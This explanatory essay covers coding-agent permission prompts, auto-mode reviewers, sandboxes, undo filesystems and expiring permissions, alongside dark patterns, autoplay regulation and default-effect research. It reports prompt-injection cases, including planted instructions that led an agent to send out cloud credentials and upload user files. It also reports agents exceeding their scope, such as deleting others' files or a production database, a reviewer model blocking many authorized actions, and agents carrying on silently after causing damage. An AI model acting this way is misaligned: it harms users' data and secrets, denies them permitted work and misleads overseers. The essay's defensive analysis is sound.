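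The zero also doesn't hold against every attacker. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes results that the researcher Rehberger published in August against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. In three sets of five runs, the attacks succeeded three, three and four times. Rehberger cautions that such small samples don't give a general success rate.

### When the request is vague

As the section on approval prompts explained, auto mode can mistake a vague remark for consent. Independent tests suggest that its error rate is much higher than 17% when requests leave out important limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files or canceling jobs. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of actions that changed something were edits inside the project,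 which the reviewer never checks. Agents sometimes edited a file to get the same result when the expected command wasn't available. Of the actions that the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in three products on the same tasks, then examined why they approved out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent tries to delete someone else's and the reviewer approves. In the original runs, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

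For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
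| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 missed one of 24 actions in Claude Code's checks, but it did this well because it refused to answer, which the program treats as a block. In another test, it blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions.

A defender can fairly reply that no reviewer could enforce a limit nobody mentioned, and that real requests are often clearer than these. When Yang and colleagues reran whole tasks with the limits stated, the agents attempted nothing out of scope in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. But those limits came from the answer key and were complete. Few users will write limits that thorough, and someone who entered auto mode by default has no particular reason to try. A person reading an approval prompt can supply the missing limit then.

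Some errors remained even with clear limits. In a common test procedure, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they were given only the job numbers, and 4% when they were also given the tool results that showed who owned each job. In one run, Codex's reviewer gave 30 medium-risk actions a low rating for authorization but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

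A clear request can also have effects the user doesn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a deployment tool that, unknown to the user, also overwrote source code. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. A person asked to approve it would probably have allowed it too. The paper proposes running commands in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In this case, the report was enough for the reviewer to block the command.

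### Whether users can check the rules

*Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents, points out that Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code. But the command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the full list of rules, which users can edit. OpenAI has gone further and made its reviewer open source.

However, users can't predict every decision by reading the rules. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's reviewer three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak check for this inconsistency by running the same case repeatedly, and they treat mixed answers as a sign that the instructions are unclear.

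Users who want a firmer limit can write a deny rule, which also applies in auto mode. In Vorwerck's account, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to forbid the most dangerous deletions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

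## The case against designs that remove stopping points

The third view is that designs that remove stopping points should be off by default, and that the law should ban some of them, because they work by preventing a decision. Approval prompts and automated reviewers both need an action to approve, whereas an endless feed gives the reader no point at which to choose whether to continue. People who hold this view don't have to show that watching a fourth episode is bad for anyone. They argue that the viewer should decide whether to watch it, and that a company that profits from the fourth episode shouldn't design its service so that it autoplays before the viewer has decided.

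### How the next item arrives

Infinite scroll needs only a short script that tracks how far the reader has scrolled. When only a few unread posts remain, the script requests another batch and adds it to the bottom of the page. If the request goes out early enough, the reader never sees a gap. Autoplay is just as simple, since the service has already selected the next video. Netflix introduced the feature in 2012 as Post-Play, and YouTube turned it on by default in 2015.

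Both features would eventually run out of material without a recommender system, the software that picks and ranks what each person sees. A series has a last episode, and a person's friends post only so much in a day. A recommender can draw on everything anyone has uploaded, so in practice the material never runs out.

The benefit of infinite scroll was small even in search results, Aza Raskin's own example of where it helps. Google began trying it there in 2021 and went back to numbered pages on desktop in 2024, explaining that loading more results automatically hadn't made people significantly more satisfied.

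In 2018 Raskin told the BBC program *Panorama* that endless scrolling gives the brain no time to catch up with its impulses, and admitted feeling guilty about it. Raskin also helped found the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against such designs. A designer's regret is poor evidence of how a feature affects users. But if Raskin's account is right, a feature can remove a decision without anyone intending it to, and definitions of manipulation that require intent would not cover such cases.

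### From tricks to attention capture

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces built to trick people, for example into buying insurance along with a flight. He collected examples on a website and named the types, including the "roach motel", a service that is easy to get into and hard to get out of.

Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, sorted examples that designers had shared online into five strategies:

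- nagging, or interrupting people again and again with the same request
- obstruction, or making a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, or hiding or delaying information that matters to the person
- interface interference, or giving some options an unfair visual advantage
- forced action, or making people do one thing in order to get another

These strategies describe shops and sign-up forms well. They fit an endless feed less well, because it doesn't obviously hide, obstruct or demand anything.

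The best-known count of dark patterns also comes from shopping. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program to collect text from about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 shopping sites and group similar passages, which the researchers then read. They found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11% of the sites, including countdown timers that ran out without changing the offer. The true share is probably higher, since the program looked only at text. It also couldn't have found a missing stopping point, because a question that has been left out of a site leaves no text to collect.

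Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered a data protection plan to nearly 2,000 Americans and varied only how hard it was to refuse. With a plain choice, 11.3% accepted. Acceptance rose to 25.8% in a mild version, which preselected acceptance, marked it as recommended and put refusal behind a button labeled "Other options". It rose to 41.9% in an aggressive version, which made people who tried to refuse sit through several screens of information with a timer on each.

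The aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but the mild ones didn't. A company that uses mild ones can therefore more than double its sign-ups without provoking many complaints, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a design is fair. The experiment is less relevant to feeds because it compared acceptance rates for one clear offer, and someone scrolling never receives an offer to accept or refuse.

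Later work extended the idea from money and data to time. In *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (2023), Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis reviewed 43 papers and described eleven patterns, including infinite scroll and "neverending autoplay". They define these patterns as ones that exploit psychological vulnerabilities to capture attention, and often lead people to lose track of their goals, lose their sense of control and later feel regret. Gray, Santos and colleagues merged ten lists from academics and regulators into *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (2024), which defines 64 types at three levels. It classes autoplay as a form of attention capture, which is in turn a form of forced action.

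Including a feature in a taxonomy doesn't show that it does harm. Regret also varies from person to person. The same five-second countdown can lead one viewer to lose a night's sleep and save another from having to find the remote.

### Which defaults are dark patterns

Every default steers people to some extent, including the font in a word processor, so steering alone is too broad a criterion. A default is a dark pattern if it fails either of two tests:

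- **Steering:** people end up with something they would not have chosen if the system had shown them the same options plainly, with equal effort for each.
- **Exit:** leaving is harder than joining.

Neither test depends on what the designer intended, and European law is moving the same way. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would forbid interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The new act would cover every trader with an online interface, which should include streaming services and companies that sell AI agents to consumers.

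The steering test compares Netflix's autoplay with a design in which each episode ends with two equal buttons, one to continue and one to stop. Autoplay steers only the viewers who would have pressed stop, and experiments that switch it off can help to estimate how many there are. The exit test is easier to apply. Netflix fails it because autoplay is on by default, while turning it off for good requires opening the account settings in a web browser. YouTube comes much closer to passing because it puts an autoplay switch on the video player. Autoplay therefore isn't always a dark pattern, and much depends on where the company puts the switch.

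A feed without an end is harder to judge, because readers can close the app whenever they like. But an app fails the exit test if it has no setting that brings back pages, because readers then can't avoid the endless feed without leaving the service, and their friends may be on it.

The "don't ask again" button in a coding agent does better, because the same prompt offers a one-time "Yes" and a "No". It still steers some people, since a developer in a hurry may grant a permanent permission that they would have refused on a settings page. Removing that permission takes only seconds longer than granting it. Calling the button a dark pattern would stretch the term, although users do have to remember that the permission exists.

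Two of the faults that Michael and Roesner found in Anthropic's products are clearer failures. Users can't revoke folder access for old sessions, which fails the exit test outright. The products also don't always ask for approval when the setting is "Needs approval", so users get behavior they had explicitly rejected.

### Leaving as easily as joining

European data protection law has included the exit test since 2018. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

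In January 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

In the United States, the principle has mostly concerned subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, sometimes without realizing it, but canceling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

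The US Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required every seller of subscriptions to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The judges did not object to the principle behind the rule. The FTC could still bring individual cases under a 2010 law that requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, as it had done against Amazon.

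The Digital Fairness Act would go further in Europe. It would put a termination button on every online subscription and stop free trials from turning into paid plans unless the customer actively accepts, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

This principle is hard to apply to a default that starts by itself, because joining takes no action and leaving always takes some. Taken literally, the principle would rule out every default that anyone might want to change, even a default font. A more sensible version would cover only defaults that keep using a person's time, money or permissions after they start. This version gives a reason to leave those defaults off, because joining and leaving would then each take one deliberate step.

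### Europe's cases and proposals

The European Parliament asked for a law against addictive design in December 2023, according to its *Digital Fairness Act*. The term had no legal meaning then. As late as August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted that "addictive design", unlike "dark patterns", didn't appear in any EU act, even in the introductory recitals. The two bills the Commission proposed in autumn 2026 are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, as *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out.

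The European Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against infinite scroll and autoplay. The Act doesn't ban either feature, but it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the Commission objects to or proposes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommender | Preliminary finding |
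| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Preliminary finding |
| 17 September | Services that minors use | KIDS Act, with limits on addictive design for under-18s | Proposed law |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
| 11 November | Businesses that sell to consumers | Digital Fairness Act, with an off switch for addictive features | Proposed law |

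In February 2026, the European Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". It concluded that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how this could harm people. TikTok already had screen-time tools, but the lawyer Barhebréus explains in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that the Commission wants the company to redesign its core features instead of relying on optional controls.

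According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, build in real screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The new defaults and the breaks would restore stopping points, while the recommender change concerns what people see before they stop.

The November finding goes further in that direction. It concerns a feed that responds to interest in sad videos or videos about body image by showing more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that a Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model". A stopping point would help only indirectly, by giving the viewer a moment to notice how the feed has changed.

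All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue.

The two bills treat children and adults very differently. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would bar social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists autoplay and endless feeds "without meaningful breaks" among the examples. These protections would apply to all users except those the provider had established were over 18. The bill would also cap use at an hour a day for 13- and 14-year-olds, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026).

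Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to let adults disable autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds this reasoning hard to accept and expects a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls tedious and people then blaming the law.

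The Commission is telling Meta to turn these features off by default under the existing law while proposing a new law that would leave them on for adults. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns a few very large platforms and the second would apply to almost any business, but Meta's lawyers will probably point out the contrast.

Article 3(3) of the bill may matter more than the off switch. As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, it makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects from unfair influence. Without this clause, a company could argue that someone who just kept scrolling made no decision that anyone could have distorted.

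Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on the bill. As drafted, it would apply twelve months after entering into force.

### American juries and state laws

American lawyers have challenged the same features through personal injury law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their services heavily since childhood. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because US law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post but gives less protection to a company's own design. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The verdict covered each service as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much harm, if any, came from the missing stopping points. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was mainly about whether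 the company had misled the public about children's safety.

Utah passed a law in 2024 requiring social media companies to disable autoplay and endless scrolling on minors' accounts. A federal judge blocked it that September, before it took effect, because it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech.

California and New York instead target the use of personal data to select posts. Their 2024 laws restrict feeds that do this, which they call "addictive feeds", for minors whose parents haven't consented. Both laws generally allow a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, even if it loads new posts endlessly. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand.

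### The platforms' reply

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Meta also rejected the accusations against it, according to Taha (2026) in *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*. Some arguments behind these denials deserve an answer.

One objection is that people like these features. Someone watching a series in the evening usually does want the next episode, and a countdown saves them a click. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that enjoying a service is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. That is fair, but the figure offered in support is weak evidence. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features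 to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are not typical users, and this group had already said it wanted regulation. Even so, about four in ten of them didn't choose the opt-in.

The platforms also point out that people can often turn off a feature they dislike. An off switch answers the charge that people are trapped if it is easy to find and the feature stays off. It is less useful to people who never think about the setting, and the objection to these designs is that they give people no reason to think about it. This is why Dittmer (2026) wants binding rules on design rather than quick fixes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

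Apple, Google and TikTok also told the Commission that new rules are unnecessary because existing EU law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. But TikTok disputes the main attempt to apply that law to its design, and the legal basis of the case against Meta is contestable, according to Verfassungsblog. If existing law doesn't clearly cover infinite scroll, that is a reason to write a clearer law.

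The most serious objection is that regulators are substituting their own taste for other people's. Broadcast television has always moved on to the next program automatically, and novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, yet nobody proposes to ban either. A rule against "excessive" use requires an official to decide how much is too much, and an official who dislikes short videos will probably set a lower limit than one who enjoys them.

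This objection works well against time limits and against judgments about which videos are good for people. It works less well against stopping points, because someone who wants another episode can still watch it with one click. Platforms can reply that "off" is also a default that most people never chose. But a viewer who wants autoplay will notice it is missing when the first episode ends and can turn it on then, while a viewer who has autoplay and doesn't want it may never be reminded of the setting.

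Stopping points can also lose their effect when they come too often. A reader who has to click "more" after every ten posts may soon click as automatically as a developer approving a fortieth command. A break at the end of an episode or after half an hour of scrolling is more likely to make someone think, because it interrupts them less often.

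## The case for limits, undo and permissions that expire

A page break or an approval prompt works only if someone is paying attention when it appears. People who hold the fourth view assume that often nobody is, and argue that whether a system asks for approval matters less than what it can access while nobody is watching, how much of its work someone can reverse, and how long it keeps its permissions.

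Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* bases its case for limits on risk, which depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company's engineers call the possible damage the "blast radius" and want to cap it, because any probabilistic reviewer will sometimes miss something.

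### How a sandbox replaces prompts

The usual way to limit the damage a program can do is to run it in a sandbox, whose limits the operating system enforces. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can by default change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read files elsewhere unless the user forbids it. Its internet traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox, which checks whether the user has allowed the destination. The same limits apply to any program the command starts.

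To approve a command, a person has to predict from its text what it will do. A sandbox makes that prediction matter much less. If someone has rewritten a project's test script since the user approved `npm test`, the sandbox still stops the new script from changing files outside the project. Claude Code can therefore run most sandboxed commands without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure whether damage also fell.

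A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any password file it can read. An agent that can change any file could alter the system to escape the network limits.

Limits can also help when someone tricks the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic running an internal security exercise tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request helps little here, because the user had unknowingly requested the theft. Auto mode's hard denial for sending secrets outside works only if the reviewer recognizes what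 the command does. A sandbox that hides the credentials file or blocks the outside address can stop the theft even if no one recognizes it.

### What limits cost and where they fail

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so it protects only people who turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Linux users may have to install two packages first, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a new security profile. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed another setting.

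Other companies chose a different default. Zed, which makes a code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, blocking network requests and any writing outside the project. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company built a sandbox instead of detailed lists of allowed commands because a sandbox could maintain the same security with fewer interruptions.

Many ordinary programs need to write outside the project, so users have to add folders to the sandbox's list of writable locations. Some programs don't work in a sandbox at all. Users can exempt these, but an exemption for every `docker` command covers everything Docker can do.

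If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally gets a prompt first, but a saved rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Someone who once saved a permission for `curl`, a program that transfers data, may therefore see no prompt when the agent runs it outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns these retries off.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own file and web tools follow the ordinary permission rules, and connected services run with the user's full access. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes this gap. Anthropic runs code this way in Cowork, its agent for office work, because it doesn't expect most users to be able to judge a shell command. But at first a fault in the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, and companies complained that their security software couldn't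 monitor activity inside it.

A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, since an agent that can edit a project can ruin it. And data can leave by a permitted route. An outside researcher found that planted instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this fault, but any allowed address might offer a similar route.

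Tighter limits also reduce what an agent can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the goal as the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still finish its task. Few users know in advance how tight that is, so they tend to start with some limits and loosen them whenever something fails.

### Fatigue against security

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, mapped this trade-off. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and placed each kind of protection by how much effort it demands and how much security it gives. Three kinds were in wide use:

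| What the user does | Products, out of 21 | Effort | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves actions as they come up | 15 | Highest | High |
| Sets limits on folders, networks and services | 16 | Moderate | Moderate, and falls over time |
| Writes rules in advance | 14 | High | Moderate to high, if the rules are formal |

None of them combines low effort with high security. The researchers chose the positions on the map by judgment rather than measurement, and part of their survey is already out of date. They found no product that relied on a model to infer what the user wanted, but four months later Claude Code's auto mode, which does something close to that, became a default.

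Wang and colleagues' most useful finding for this debate is that limits widen with every "always allow" click and every session-wide permission, and almost nothing narrows them again. They found only two products that supported any narrowing. They must have meant more than deleting a rule by hand, since Claude Code allows that. They blame overly broad limits for an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during what was supposed to be development work.

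### Undo, and 290 cases of damaged files

When a harmful action falls within the limits, it matters whether anyone can reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent without permission prompts.) The reports cover 158 cases of actual harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

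User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users what they needed to know. For example, it showed a routine command such as `python3 setup.py` but not the code the script would run. Some reports fall into both groups. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around the model to 218. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds, and repeated offers to run the command outside the sandbox pushed users to switch the sandbox off.

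In the reports where researchers could tell how reversible the damage was, 40% involved permanent damage, 29% involved damage that took substantial work to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to fix. 83% of users noticed the damage at once, but the agents usually didn't detect it, and in 68% of cases they carried on as if nothing had happened.

Public reports are a skewed sample. People are more likely to write about a lost hard drive than a lost paragraph, and they can't report damage they never noticed. Someone who reads a prompt and refuses a disastrous command usually has nothing to report, so the study can't measure how often prompts work. It still shows that many people who lost files had no good way to get them back.

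Programmers already have Git, which records versions of their code. But Git covers only the files they choose to track, and 42% of the damage in the study reached beyond the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files) with undo built in:

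1. The agent runs a command without a prompt. YoloFS puts any changes in a separate store and leaves the original files alone, though to the agent the changes seem to have taken effect. This is called staging.
2. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot, a record of how the files stand, and gives the agent a list of what the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. Such a rollback doesn't erase the abandoned attempt, so the user can still inspect it.
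4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies them, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't apply them itself.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. The user can answer just for that request or save a rule for the file or folder, which applies whichever command tries to open it. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. A user who doesn't respond therefore keeps control, as with an ordinary approval prompt, but far fewer actions have to wait.

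To test self-correction, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine tasks with hidden side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, for instance when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. Those changes stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion unusually easy to spot.

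On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's average interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, and the success rate was 99% with it and 98% without it. Codex, using its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions. The count includes only interruptions where the agent couldn't continue without an answer, so it leaves out the final review. A script answered every request, so the test shows that the design interrupts less, but not that people would find the bad changes in that review.

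### What undo cannot reach

Rolling back files doesn't unsend an email, make a leaked password secret again or return money. In the file study, 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks were leaks of secrets. The share of irreversible harm is probably higher for agents that handle mail or payments.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To reverse the contract changes and payments, the company would need help from banks and suppliers,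 and perhaps from a court.

Undoing a faulty change can break work that colleagues have since built on it. Restoring a whole disk to yesterday's snapshot can also erase the user's own work from this morning.

Supporters of this view therefore still want prompts for some actions. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much harm they could do, so people would mainly approve the few that are both serious and permanent. The six agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and CyberScoop notes that they say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which is stricter than most companies would like.

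### Permissions that run out

A one-time permission ends with the action, and a session permission ends with the session. A permanent permission lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, which may be long after the task that justified it is over. Anthropic points out that an online tool can also change after a user approves it, because its operator can alter it at any time.

Permanent permissions accumulate. Besides the 62% of Claude Code's users who had skipped prompts or clicked "don't ask again", 49.5% of active terminal users had written a shell rule by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that this second share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Both figures count anyone who has ever done these things, so they would tend to rise even if nobody's habits changed, and they don't measure how many of the rules people still want.

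Phones and browsers already have permissions that expire. Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has offered one-time access to the camera, microphone and location, and has reset the permissions of apps that people haven't opened for a few months. Chrome began removing unused site permissions in 2023, according to Android Authority.

In October 2025 Google extended this to notifications. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that people interact with fewer than 1% of the notifications they receive. Chrome now withdraws a site's permission if the site sends many notifications and the user hardly ever responds. The user sees a notice and can restore the permission or turn the feature off. In Google's tests, overload fell significantly while total clicks on notifications barely changed, which suggests that people lost few notifications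 they used. But Agarwal gives no figures for either result, and clicks don't capture all of a notification's value, since a person can read a storm warning without tapping it.

Field data since then is harder to interpret. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports that Chrome cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026. But Google also limited how fast disruptive sites could send messages, redesigned the permission request and removed networks of abusive sites, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from expiring permissions.

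Chrome's rule wouldn't transfer well to coding agents, because it revokes only permissions that go unused. A forgotten permission for an old deployment tool would lapse, but a far more dangerous blanket permission for Python would survive because the agent uses it every day. Broad permissions need to expire after a fixed time or at the end of a task. The six agencies similarly recommend short-lived credentials for agents. Cowork already gives its virtual machine a separate access token for each session, but Michael and Roesner found that its old sessions kept their access to folders.

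### Carelessness and returning prompts

Undo may make people careless. Someone who knows they can reject the changes later has less reason to watch the agent, and the review may be no better than the prompts it replaced. In one of Zhong and colleagues' performance tests, the final step applied changes to more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to check one by one.

Defenders can reply that carelessness matters less when mistakes are easy to reverse, and that people may pay more attention to one large decision than to forty small ones. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, which fits the second point but doesn't prove it. The reply is weaker when one command has both reversible and irreversible effects. A script can change a file and also send a copy to a stranger, and a user who is used to undoing file changes may forget about the copy, which can't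 be taken back.

The drawback of expiry is that each permission that runs out can trigger a new prompt. If the prompts return often, people will renew permissions as automatically as they first granted them. An agent working overnight could also stop at 3 a.m. because a permission ran out, which would be far worse than a missed notification. Chrome avoids most of the prompting by removing the permission and leaving people to restore it if they miss it. An agent could do much the same by letting permissions lapse between tasks and asking again only when a new task needs them.

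## Do people keep a default because they want it?

Companies often treat the number of people who keep a default as a measure of how many want it, while critics attribute it to inertia. The number alone can't distinguish preference from inertia, so researchers give similar people different defaults and compare the results. If people know what they want and can get it easily, they should end up with much the same thing whichever default they start with.

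### Retirement saving and organ donation

The best-known field evidence comes from American workplace pensions called 401(k) plans, in which employees put part of each paycheck into a retirement account. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that switched from requiring new employees to sign up for its plan to enrolling them automatically. By default, 3% of their pay went into a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns, but they could opt out or choose another rate or fund.

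With automatic enrollment, 86% of new employees took part, compared with about half of those hired under the old rule. That comparison understates the effect because the employees hired earlier had more time to sign up on their own. Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the increase among new hires at 48 percentage points. Company-wide participation rose by only 11 points in the first fifteen months because the new default didn't apply to existing employees.

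Higher participation could mean that many people wanted to save but hadn't got around to the form. That doesn't easily explain Madrian and Shea's finding that a substantial fraction of the employees who joined automatically also kept the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. New recruits' taste in investments is unlikely to have changed on the day the company changed its rule. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Employees who would otherwise have signed up at 6% saved half as much if they kept the default.

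Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, ran an online experiment that also included a group with no default. They asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor:

| What happens if the person does nothing | Share who agree to donate |
|---|---|
| They are not a donor (opt-in) | 42% |
| They are a donor (opt-out) | 82% |
| No default, the person has to answer | 79% |

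From the last row, we can estimate how many people kept a default they didn't want. In the opt-in group, 58% remained non-donors, but only 21% declined in the group that had to answer. If the groups were otherwise alike, at most 21 of every 58 opt-in non-donors would have declined if asked directly, so at least 37, nearly two-thirds, kept a default they would not have chosen. In the opt-out group, 82% remained donors, close to the 79% who chose to donate without a default, so most of them could have been content with it.

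So the claim that people keep a default because they want it can be roughly true of one default and false of its opposite, even with the same question and population. The answers were hypothetical, though, and people may agree to donate more readily in an online study than at a licensing office.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. Between 4.25% and 27.5% of people had consented in the opt-in countries, compared with between 85.9% and 99.98% in the opt-out countries. The opt-out percentages exaggerate how many people agree to donate, because they count everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about organ donation.

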